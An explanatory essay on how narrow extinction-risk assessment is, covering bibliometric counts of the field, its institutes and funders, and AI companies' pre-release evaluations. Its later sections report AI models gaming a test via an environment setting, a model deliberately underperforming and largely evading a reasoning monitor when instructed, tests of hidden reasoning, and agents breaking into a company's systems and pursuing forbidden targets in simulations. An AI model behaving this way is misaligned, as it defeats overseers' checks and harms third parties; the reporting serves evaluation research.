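# How narrow are the methods and expert communities of extinction-risk assessment?

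## What is an extinction-risk assessment, and how could it be narrow?

An extinction-risk assessment is a study of how humanity might die out and how likely that is, usually within a stated period such as the next century. These studies most often cover asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. University institutes, think tanks, government agencies and technology companies produce them, and some governments now ask for them. In 2022 the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment covering the next 30 years.

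Few people assess extinction risk. Critics say that these assessors share methods, backgrounds, funders and values, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Others answer that the field is broader than its critics think, or that any young field has only a small group of specialists. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the assessors are assessing, and the vocabulary is messy.

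### Three overlapping terms

Extinction risk is the probability that every human being dies, but this definition is not settled. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, the study that the research organisation RAND wrote to meet the 2022 Act, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) note that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. They add that people disagree about whether minds uploaded to computers would continue humanity or replace it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. The concern is therefore premature extinction.

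Existential risk is a wider category than extinction risk. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. He called a disaster "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it destroys them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, which includes the end of Earth-originating intelligent life and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom noted that endurable does not mean acceptable, since a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be endurable in his sense.

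Global catastrophic risk is the risk of very great harm across the world from which recovery may be possible. The threshold for such harm is a matter of convention. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace it from 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, through 10% of the world's population, to a recent proposal of 25% together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They call the first two figures arbitrary, which seems fair, but the choice of threshold affects which events count. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at most about 5.4% of humanity, so it was a global catastrophe by the oldest threshold but not by either newer one. Covid-19 also falls far short of both newer thresholds. Its recorded deaths, some 7 million, are below the oldest threshold too, but the highest estimates of its toll, about 20 million, are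 well above it, and economic losses alone can be enough to meet that threshold.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and never falls. Everyone might live out a natural lifespan under it, so humanity would not be extinct. It would still be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition and on Ord's, because humanity would have permanently lost its prospects. It would not be one under the 2022 Act, which defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. If the regime came to power without killing a tenth of the population, it would not meet the 10% test for a global catastrophe either. Two assessors who agree on how likely each outcome is can therefore publish very different figures for "existential risk" because they define the term differently.

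### What an assessor has to do

Extinction-risk assessment involves three tasks: identifying hazards, estimating their likelihood and severity, and judging what level of risk is acceptable. The first atomic bomb test, in 1945, involved all three. Some of the people building the bomb identified a hazard when they feared that the explosion might "ignite" the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction. Estimating the risk meant working out whether such a reaction could sustain itself, and the result was reassuring. Bostrom writes that we now know this outcome was physically impossible, but he still counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people involved could not be sure. Finally, somebody had to decide that the remaining risk was small enough to accept on behalf of everyone alive, almost none of whom knew about it.

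Estimation is the part that looks like ordinary science, and it gets most of the attention. Identification depends on what the assessors know and can imagine, and they cannot estimate the risk from a hazard they have not thought of. Acceptability is a value judgement about what the benefits of a technology are worth, how much future generations count, and who may take risks on behalf of others.

Official assessments often cover only part of this. Willis and colleagues list the activities that the Act called for, including describing scenarios, estimating likelihoods and consequences where feasible, and explaining what limits the estimates. The list does not include judging how much risk the public should accept. The RAND team also took its six hazards from the Act instead of identifying them independently, and Sundaram and Mani say that Congress's criteria for choosing its examples remain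 unclear.

### Where the field came from

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the prehistory of existential risk studies to writers of speculative fiction, such as Mary Shelley and H. G. Wells, and to "concerned scientists". The scientists included Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, whose 1955 manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and Carl Sagan, who in 1983 modelled with four colleagues how soot from burning cities could block out the sun. They tended to study how one cause could lead to one disaster, and they wrote to alarm politicians and the public. On this account, the field itself began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and has developed in three waves. The first combined transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, with total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is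 the one with the greatest sum of well-being. The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 and tries to find the ways of doing the most good. This wave brought a habit of calculating expected value, longtermism, and a lot of money. The third came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers ask how global systems fail and what makes people vulnerable, and they don't share a single ethical theory.

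The waves overlap, and many researchers have moved between them without feeling that they had changed their minds. Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, so it is unsurprising that their history ends there. Sundaram and Mani summarise the same history but put Bostrom in the second wave, which in effect makes the concerned scientists the first. This difference bears on the charge of narrowness, because a field founded by physicists, biologists and climate modellers looks broad from the start, whereas one founded by a single philosopher's paper in 2002 looks as if it has had to be broadened since.

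### Five kinds of narrowness

"Narrow" can mean at least five things here, and critics do not always say which they have in mind.

A field is narrow in its methods if most of its estimates come from the same kind of procedure. Beard and Torres fault the early work for sorting risks by their principal cause and then tracing the path from cause to disaster, which works well only when the paths are few and simple. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, add that Bayesian epistemology still guides much of the research. It treats probability as a degree of belief, which a person can state for any event and revise as evidence comes in. One could establish this kind of narrowness by counting the methods behind published estimates, but showing that it does harm would require applying a different method to the same hazard and getting a different answer.

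An assessment can be narrow in the **disciplines** it draws on, which can be judged from degrees, departments and reference lists. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, use "integrated assessment" for an analysis that combines several lines of research on a practical problem, and they regard such work as inherently interdisciplinary. In a pandemic, for example, virologists working alone might assess the virus correctly but miss what happens to the food supply when lorry drivers fall ill.

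**People and places.** Authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8% of the publications that Sundaram and Mani found, and Beard and Torres describe the community as "overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied, and English speaking". The evidence for this kind of narrowness is head counts, which are easier to get than the evidence for any other kind on the list.

**Funding and institutions.** Grant records can show that a few donors pay for most of the work, but showing that the money altered a finding would require testimony from researchers or a comparison between funded and unfunded work on the same question. Beard and Torres suggest that some scholars may have kept criticism of effective altruism to themselves for fear that resources would go elsewhere, but they do not document a case. Such self-censorship is hard to document because the criticism is never published.

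**Values.** Beard and Hobson say that much of the research rests on consequentialism, the family of ethical theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Surveys of researchers and a close reading of their texts could confirm this. How much an assessor's ethics matter depends on the task. They should not affect an estimate of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but they should have some effect on which hazards seem worth studying and a very large effect on how much risk seems tolerable.

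These vary independently, so evidence of one is not evidence of another. The RAND study had separate specialists for each of its six hazards, so it is hard to call it narrow in disciplines. But it was produced by one organisation, funded by one government, and based throughout on a structured review of published literature. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, in which 272 experts from a range of countries answered a questionnaire in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing those of the group. It involved many more people from many more places than the RAND study, but all of them were specialists in AI risk answering the same questions in the same format.

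### From concentration to error

The physicists of 1945 were narrow on almost any count. They came largely from one discipline and worked in secret on one government's money. They were also right about the atmosphere. Anyone who wanted to dispute their result needed to find a mistake in the physics, and pointing out who had done the calculation would have got them nowhere. (Being right about the physics did not, however, give them any special standing to accept the risk for everybody else.)

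An account of who the assessors are must therefore also explain how their makeup affects their results, which is much harder, as the Delphi study shows. It reports that 68% of its experts were male, that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general, and that the participants had no track record as forecasters. If volunteers are more worried, the ratings are probably too high, but the share of men doesn't by itself indicate whether they are too high or too low. Beard and Torres suggest one way it might matter. They cite a 2015 reanalysis of 40 studies, in which men preferred utilitarian judgements more strongly than women did when utilitarian and duty-based principles conflicted, and they infer that a more balanced field might do less plugging of numbers into decision theory. They may be right, but people who choose to spend their careers on human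 extinction are not a random sample of either sex, and a difference in moral judgement need not lead to a difference in estimated probability.

Concentration makes agreement among assessors weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose that *n* assessors make errors of similar size, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent assessors. A hundred assessors are therefore equivalent to about nine independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and to about two if it is 0.5. All hundred may still be correct, but their agreement should impress an outsider much less if they trained together, read the same papers and used the same method.

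### No outcomes to check against

In most fields nobody needs to work this out in advance, because mistakes show up in the results. If an insurer's actuaries all share the same blind spot, the company finds out when the claims come in. Bostrom notes that people learned to manage dangerous animals, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error over many cases. Human extinction offers no earlier cases to learn from and no second trial. In a footnote to *Existential Risks*, he observes that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there would be no chance of collecting the winnings, and for the same reason nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true.

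Humanity's survival is also weak evidence about which estimate is right. Suppose one assessor puts the risk of extinction this century at 1 in 6 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The first gives humanity about an 83% chance of surviving the century, and the second gives it 99.9%. Someone who began by giving the two assessors equal credence, and then lived through the entire century, would move only to about 45% for the first and 55% for the second.

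Parts of an estimate can still be tested, though how much depends on the hazard. Craters and telescope observations provide evidence about asteroids, and Willis and colleagues report that an object about three kilometres across strikes roughly once in 10 million years. For the largest volcanic eruptions they give an interval of about 15,000 years, but caution that the geological record has gaps. By contrast, published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence on likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. It hardly matters who makes an estimate when the number comes from the rock record, but without such evidence assessors have to rely on their own judgement, which is shaped by their training, methods and values. This is the case for most human-made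 hazards, and Beard and Hobson find that the field concentrates, "arguably disproportionately", on technologies such as AI and biotechnology.

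## Who does the academic research?

Most of the evidence about who writes the field's publications comes from two counts. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) did the larger one in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, which they describe as the first systematic bibliometric analysis of the field. A bibliometric analysis uses publications, reference lists and authors' details as data. Sundaram and Mani did a smaller count for their review and call it crude. Both counts found that most of the literature comes from the United States and Britain. How far this finding applies to research on human extinction in general depends on which publications each study counted.

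### Counting the literature

In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, for documents with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. The search returned 3,437 documents, but many had nothing to do with human extinction, because writers also use "existential risk" for threats to an industry or a patient. "Global catastrophic risk" is a more reliable search term because hardly anyone outside the field uses it.

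The team sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. Each shared reference strengthens the link between two documents by 1 divided by the number of documents in the collection that cite it. A study of volcanic ash cited only by those two documents adds 1/2, while a classic cited by 200 documents adds only 1/200. Without this division, a few famous works would link most documents to one another. The team discarded documents that shared few or no references with the main group. They used VOSviewer, a standard program for this kind of analysis, to group documents with similar reference lists into clusters, and dropped any cluster of five documents or fewer.

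The rest of the filtering relied on human judgement. Each member of the team read the titles and abstracts and wrote a short description of every cluster. They removed eight clusters that most of them considered irrelevant, then three more that on closer reading contained very few relevant documents. This left ten clusters containing 1,105 documents, about a third of what the search had returned. An anonymous referee of Jehn, Engler and colleagues' preprint, *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), thought the methods solid but noted that a repeat would probably not give exactly the same results, because so much depends on how the researchers interpret the articles. Everyone on the team had already worked or published in the field.

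Roughly half of the original documents were outside the main group, either because they cited different works or because OpenAlex listed their references incorrectly. The team reviewed these by hand and discussed the relevant ones separately. They include several critiques of the field, such as *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), which argues that a single "techno-utopian approach" dominates it. The author statistics come from the ten clusters, so they leave out some of the papers that criticise who does the research.

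### What the ten clusters contain

| Cluster | What its documents discuss |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, classifications, methods of estimating risk, the ethics of the far future |
| Artificial intelligence | Scenarios of catastrophe, arguments that the danger is overstated, nearer-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to global catastrophe, security, the dangers of solar geoengineering |
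| Governance | International institutions and law, innovation, solar geoengineering again |
| Pandemics | How governments handle outbreaks, usually with Covid-19 as the example |
| Transhumanism | Moral enhancement, longer lives and their effects on risk |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people judge unlikely disasters, the influence of science fiction |
| Global resilience and food security | How to feed people if soot or ash blocks the sun or the power grid fails, island refuges |
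| Risk management and mitigation | How crises spread through connected systems, lessons from past disasters |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, its possible misuse, scans of the horizon for new developments |

These clusters are based on reference lists, so they match subjects only loosely. For example, Ord's *The Precipice*, a general survey of existential risk, is grouped with the papers on food.

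Jehn and colleagues found about 10 documents a year around 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. From 2000 to 2010 most of the literature belonged to the Foundations and Governance clusters. Since then it has spread more evenly, and the food security cluster began only in 2015. This is decent evidence that the field is not narrow in its disciplines, or at least that it is less narrow than it was. But when a field publishes ten papers a year, a handful of people determine the topics, so almost any growth will look like diversification. Many of the documents in the wider clusters are also mainly about something else and mention global catastrophe only as a point for discussion. Food security is an exception, since that cluster grew directly out of the foundational works, but it is also where a small group of authors is most dominant.

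About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, with climate change close behind, and nearly all the other clusters discuss AI to some extent. The preprint attributed this focus to the field's origins. Its other referee objected that Bostrom's 2002 paper has only one paragraph on AI, that the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* has only one chapter on it, and that the focus came later, as people studied the topic more. The published version grants that the 2002 paper mentions AI only in passing, but maintains that much of the early work gave it major attention. Publication counts are compatible with both explanations, but the share of papers on AI is weaker evidence about the hazard if the founders' interests set the agenda than if researchers turned to AI after looking at the alternatives.

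### The authors and where they work

About 75% of the authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Men may make up a larger share of the most prolific authors than of the rest, but ten names are too few to establish this. If ten authors were picked at random from a group that is 75% male, all ten would be men about 6% of the time (0.75^10). Many of the most prolific authors work on food security, where about 85% of authors are men, and at that rate all ten would be men about 20% of the time.

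It is harder to say whether the field's gender imbalance is unusual. Jehn and colleagues attribute it partly to science in general, where men also predominate among authors, but they give no figure for science as a whole. Their clusters allow a rougher comparison. Pandemics and biotechnology have nearly equal numbers of men and women, whereas Foundations, AI, and Risk management are heavily male. One would expect this pattern if the field had inherited its imbalance from the disciplines that supply its researchers, which include philosophy and some male-dominated sciences. If so, critics could still call the imbalance a problem, but neighbouring fields would share it.

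The concentration of output is more distinctive. A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in the Foundations cluster and especially in the food security cluster, but not in the other eight. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most. Influence is also concentrated, but in different people. Based on citations and OpenAlex's relevance score, the team judges Bostrom, Ord and the astronomer Milan Ćirković to be the most influential researchers in the field so far. Cremer and Kemp report that in May 2021 two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. The comparison slightly favors Bostrom, since his papers date from 2002 and 2013 and the other from 2018, but a few extra years would not close a gap that large.

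Jehn and colleagues estimate that around 60% of publications come from the United States and Britain. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, and few authors come from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Using the commercial database Scopus, Sundaram and Mani found shares of 64.8% for the United States and Britain, 38.8% for other European countries, 3.6% for southern and south-eastern Asia, 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa.

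These shares come to 111.7%, even before adding Canada, Australia, China or Japan. The review does not explain why, but it probably counts a paper once for every country in which one of its authors works. A paper by one author in Oxford and another in Berlin would then add to both the British and European totals. Each share therefore indicates how often a region takes part in the research. If the 64.8% is the sum of the American and British shares, it counts papers with authors in both countries twice, so fewer than 64.8% of papers have an author in either country.

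Searching in English probably biases the figures the other way, toward the two dominant countries. Sundaram and Mani say their count covers the English-language literature, and Jehn and colleagues searched for two English phrases. A Japanese or Brazilian paper on human extinction would appear in either count only if it had an English abstract or included the English term. The two countries' lead is too large to come entirely from the search, but neither study shows how much of it does.

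The two counts also support each other less than they seem to, because Lalitha Sundaram is an author of both. Luke Kemp is an author of both the larger study and *Democratising Risk*. Baum and Denkenberger, the two most prolific authors in the data, commented on drafts of the study that ranked them. These overlaps illustrate how few people do this kind of work, but they aren't a reason to doubt the numbers, since the team has published its data and code.

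### The institutes

Many of the most prolific authors work or have worked at one of four organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom was based, was founded in 2005 and has since closed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the independent Global Catastrophic Risk Institute were both founded in 2011. The fourth is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how people could eat after a catastrophe that stopped ordinary farming. OpenAlex records universities but mostly not the institutes inside them, so the team presumably based this list more on its knowledge of the field than on the data.

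Cremer and Kemp, then at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes respectively, wrote that most of the field was based in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Jehn and colleagues think this geographic concentration makes it hard for people elsewhere to enter the field. The few conferences on the subject take place almost exclusively in the United States and Britain, and no journal covers its full range. Even *Futures* is a main outlet for only one cluster of papers, Foundations.

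Other organisations raise awareness or connect researchers with policy. The Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit concerned with global governance, began in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute began in 2014. The foundation has published a report on catastrophic risks since 2016 and now does so every two years, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* (2025). Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a newer think tank, works on Latin American perspectives.

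Sundaram and Mani state that no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly focuses on global catastrophic or existential risk, but their own appendix contradicts this for Asia. It lists four university institutes as mainly dedicated to studying these risks: the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, Kyoto University's Graduate School of Advanced Integrated Studies in Human Survivability, and Peking University's Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity. The Oxford institute has closed, so two of the remaining three are in Asia. Sundaram and Mani may have used "explicitly" to exclude these two, since neither has "existential risk" in its name, but "human survivability" seems explicit enough. Their statement seems safer for Africa, where the appendix lists only the African Centre for Disaster Studies, whose name suggests a wider remit.

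The rest of the appendix lists 14 more university centres for which existential risk is one focus among several. Eleven are in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, Denmark and Germany.

### The money

A few very rich people have paid for much of this research. Cremer and Kemp compiled a list of donors up to December 2021, which they describe as indicative rather than comprehensive. The Future of Life Institute started with $10 million from Elon Musk and later launched a $25 million programme on AI safety with support from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Jaan Tallinn, another technology millionaire, co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Musk sat on its advisory board.

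The largest donor on the list by far is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker founded by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It had given over 14 million dollars to the Future of Humanity Institute and 55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. By subject, it had given 37 million dollars to projects on global catastrophic risk, 99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and 196 million to work on potential risks from AI. If these categories do not overlap, AI received about 59% of their combined total, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the publications. These shares are not strictly comparable, because some of the AI grants were unrelated to existential risk and a lot of AI research is never published in a journal.

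These figures are nearly five years old. They also list gifts but not the field's total income, so they do not show what share of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, or how much universities and governments contributed. Public bodies do pay for some of the work. For example, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned the review by Sundaram and Mani.

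Open Philanthropy continued to fund research in the field, including a 2025 study by Jehn and colleagues. The study shows no obvious sign of the donor's preferences. It describes the field as dominated by men and by two countries, and recommends more research on topics other than AI, which had received most of the donor's money. *Democratising Risk* also came out of institutes with wealthy backers, two in this case, and criticised the influence of such backers. These papers show that the money has not prevented open criticism, but two examples are too few to show that researchers in general feel free to do the same.

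### Who the search leaves out

The study searched for the field's own vocabulary, so it missed researchers who study the same risks in other terms. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own in the study, although scientists have worked on it since 1945. They formed a community with its own terms long before anyone spoke of global catastrophic risk, and most have seen no need to change. The search therefore missed research that uses climate simulations to estimate how much food would be left after a nuclear war. It even missed a paper by Jehn himself on growing seaweed to feed people after a nuclear war, because it never uses either search term.

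The same applies to asteroids, the collapse of ecosystems and much of the research on extreme climate change. Jehn and colleagues found no document that explicitly treats conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, though political scientists write extensively about such conflict. They suggest that hazards that have drawn attention only in the past two decades, such as AI, are more likely to be linked to the field's terms because no older community was already studying them. This would make AI look more dominant than it is among everyone who studies possible catastrophes. By contrast, a survey cited in the study found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library concerned nuclear war.

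Including all these specialists would broaden the range of disciplines and probably the geography too. The University of Helsinki, for instance, has a group working on global food shocks that never appears in the clusters. So the counts are evidence of narrowness among people who call their subject existential or global catastrophic risk, but not among everyone whose research bears on whether humanity might die out. This distinction matters less if the people who study the hazards together and compare them come mostly from the smaller group.

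The search also missed much of the work by people at the centre of the field. Much of the technical research on AI risk appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to collect this research, which found only a small fraction of it in conventional academic outlets. Sundaram and Mani also mention the Effective Altruism Forum and informally circulated Google Documents. Including these sources would again raise AI's share of the research, and might well make the field look more concentrated than it does from journals alone.

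## Who assesses the risk in companies, governments and international bodies?

Academic researchers cannot examine an unreleased AI model unless the company that built it gives them access. Most direct evidence of what the newest models can do therefore comes from the companies' own pre-release tests and from a few outside organisations they invite. Governments also assess catastrophic risks, but they mostly rely on published research or their own officials. Two international panels of experts now review the evidence on AI for governments.

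### How a company assesses its own model

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, follow roughly the same procedure. Each company names a few dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each. Before it releases a model, it tests whether the model has crossed any threshold. If the model has, the company judges whether its safeguards are good enough for release. It then publishes its tests and reasoning in a report called a system card. The procedure doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

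OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. Its two main capability levels are High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole engineering process without human involvement.

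On 7 August 2026, while preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. It released Astra two days later.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Both conditions are qualitative, so OpenAI had to decide what evidence would satisfy them.

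Some of that evidence is ordinary measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

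OpenAI's own security experts then had Astra attack real software, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts discovered that this version lacked some of the browser's normal defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

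That makes one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra from outside, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while the older model solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could have concluded that Astra fell short of Critical. OpenAI took the more cautious view, although this meant delaying parts of Astra's development and restricting access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The same room for interpretation would also have let OpenAI choose a more convenient reading.

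### What the biology cut-offs rest on

In biology, OpenAI does use numbers, comparing the model's scores with those of human specialists on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. It also reports what each score would be if every refusal counted as a success, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score below its actual ability.

| Test for the High level | Cut-off | Source of the cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
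|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | Most common expert answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 12 scientists with PhDs | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as passed and treats Astra as High. Without the adjustment for refusals, it would have counted two. The adjustment is sensible, but it is a judgment call, as is setting the bar at roughly the 80th percentile of experts in three of the tests.

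The cut-offs for Critical rest more openly on opinion. OpenAI admits that they are hard to set, and it chose those for three new tests after discussing them internally and surveying 14 outside experts. In one test, a model receives laboratory results for about half of a set of mutations in a harmless human protein and predicts the rest. OpenAI uses this task as a proxy for the skill of designing a new pathogen. The cut-off for Critical is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best version of Astra scored 0.40.

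The tests can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to biology. OpenAI retired one after finding that early versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect. A more serious problem is deliberate failure. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it hides its abilities of its own accord, but it does make a low score less reassuring than it used to be.

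### From a threshold to a probability of extinction

After OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it had to decide whether the model's safeguards were adequate. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also ran simulations based on a real incident in which its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In these, the older model went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. Four private firms looked for ways around the safeguards and found none serious enough to meet the agreed criteria. OpenAI's own searches had found some, which it then tried to close.

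OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders determined that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. They gave no figure for the remaining risk or for the level they would have considered too high. Like the physicists of 1945, they decided for everyone else what risk was acceptable, but they also run the company that sells the product.

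None of this gives a probability of extinction, and OpenAI does not claim that it does. For cyber misuse, it considered three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system costing billions of dollars. Humanity would survive all three. To calculate the probability of extinction from Astra's test results, someone would also have to estimate the chances that a person or the model attempts a catastrophic attack, that the safeguards fail, that the attack causes a global catastrophe, and that nobody survives it.

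Each estimate would be conditional on the one before, so the overall risk is their product. To use invented figures, four chances of 1 in 10 would give a risk of 1 in 10,000, while four chances of 1 in 2 would give 1 in 16. Two assessors could therefore agree on every one of Astra's scores and still differ by a factor of 625 on the risk. Tests of safeguards give some evidence about the second link, but a refusal rate on a chosen set of prompts is not the chance that a determined attacker fails. The other links need different evidence, or the probabilistic models of AI risk that some researchers have built.

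Anthropic's procedure leaves at least as much to judgement. The company assesses whether a model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) or new ones (CB-2). For Claude Opus 5, it answered yes to CB-1 and no to CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, so it is risky to compare a "no" under one version with a "no" under the other. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside examination of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also highlights how much the finding depends on tests that people have to run by hand.

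Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The employees were well placed to know whether the model could do a junior colleague's job, but they shared an employer, a set of tools and a stake in the answer. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.3, their average would be about as precise as that of three independent judges.

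### The outside testers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, appears in almost every account of outside testing. Its work with AI companies began informally. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it some non-public access and free computing time for trial evaluations, and that it wanted formal arrangements instead. By 2025 it was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, and METR says the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for this work.

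The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but it also works with what a company provides. For the Astra system card, it examined whether the model could escape monitoring by reasoning without writing its thoughts down. When reasoning this way, Astra reached a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems, up from 3.6 minutes for its predecessor. The institute did not have time to complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent, so it made no claim about whether monitors would catch the model in practice.

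A third outside tester, the non-profit SecureBio, studies catastrophic biological risks. It supplied the 322 virology questions in OpenAI's assessment, and when it tested Astra separately, it reported a similar score, 57.8%, on what appears to be the same test. Repeating a test guards against careless or dishonest results but can't show whether the questions were the right ones. SecureBio and METR also evaluate models for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so an error in their methods would affect both companies' assessments.

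*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by the blogger SE Gyges, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The comparison with accountants is partly fair, but almost everyone able to evaluate a frontier model has worked near the people who build them. Assessors have also shown more independence than these ties would suggest. METR itself publicised the survey of 16 employees, and Irregular's results did not fully support OpenAI's designation. Friendship may do more harm by influencing which questions assessors choose, since this can happen without anyone suppressing a result.

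### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give teams of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. The signatories wanted evaluators to control what they publish and to have no other significant business with the companies. Their condition most relevant to narrowness was that each company should take in several organisations with different viewpoints and let them report where they disagreed.

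At the end of the month, several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the accord did not specify who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or who they would report to.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. The joint group fails the letter's condition on other business. Two weeks after the accord, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results.

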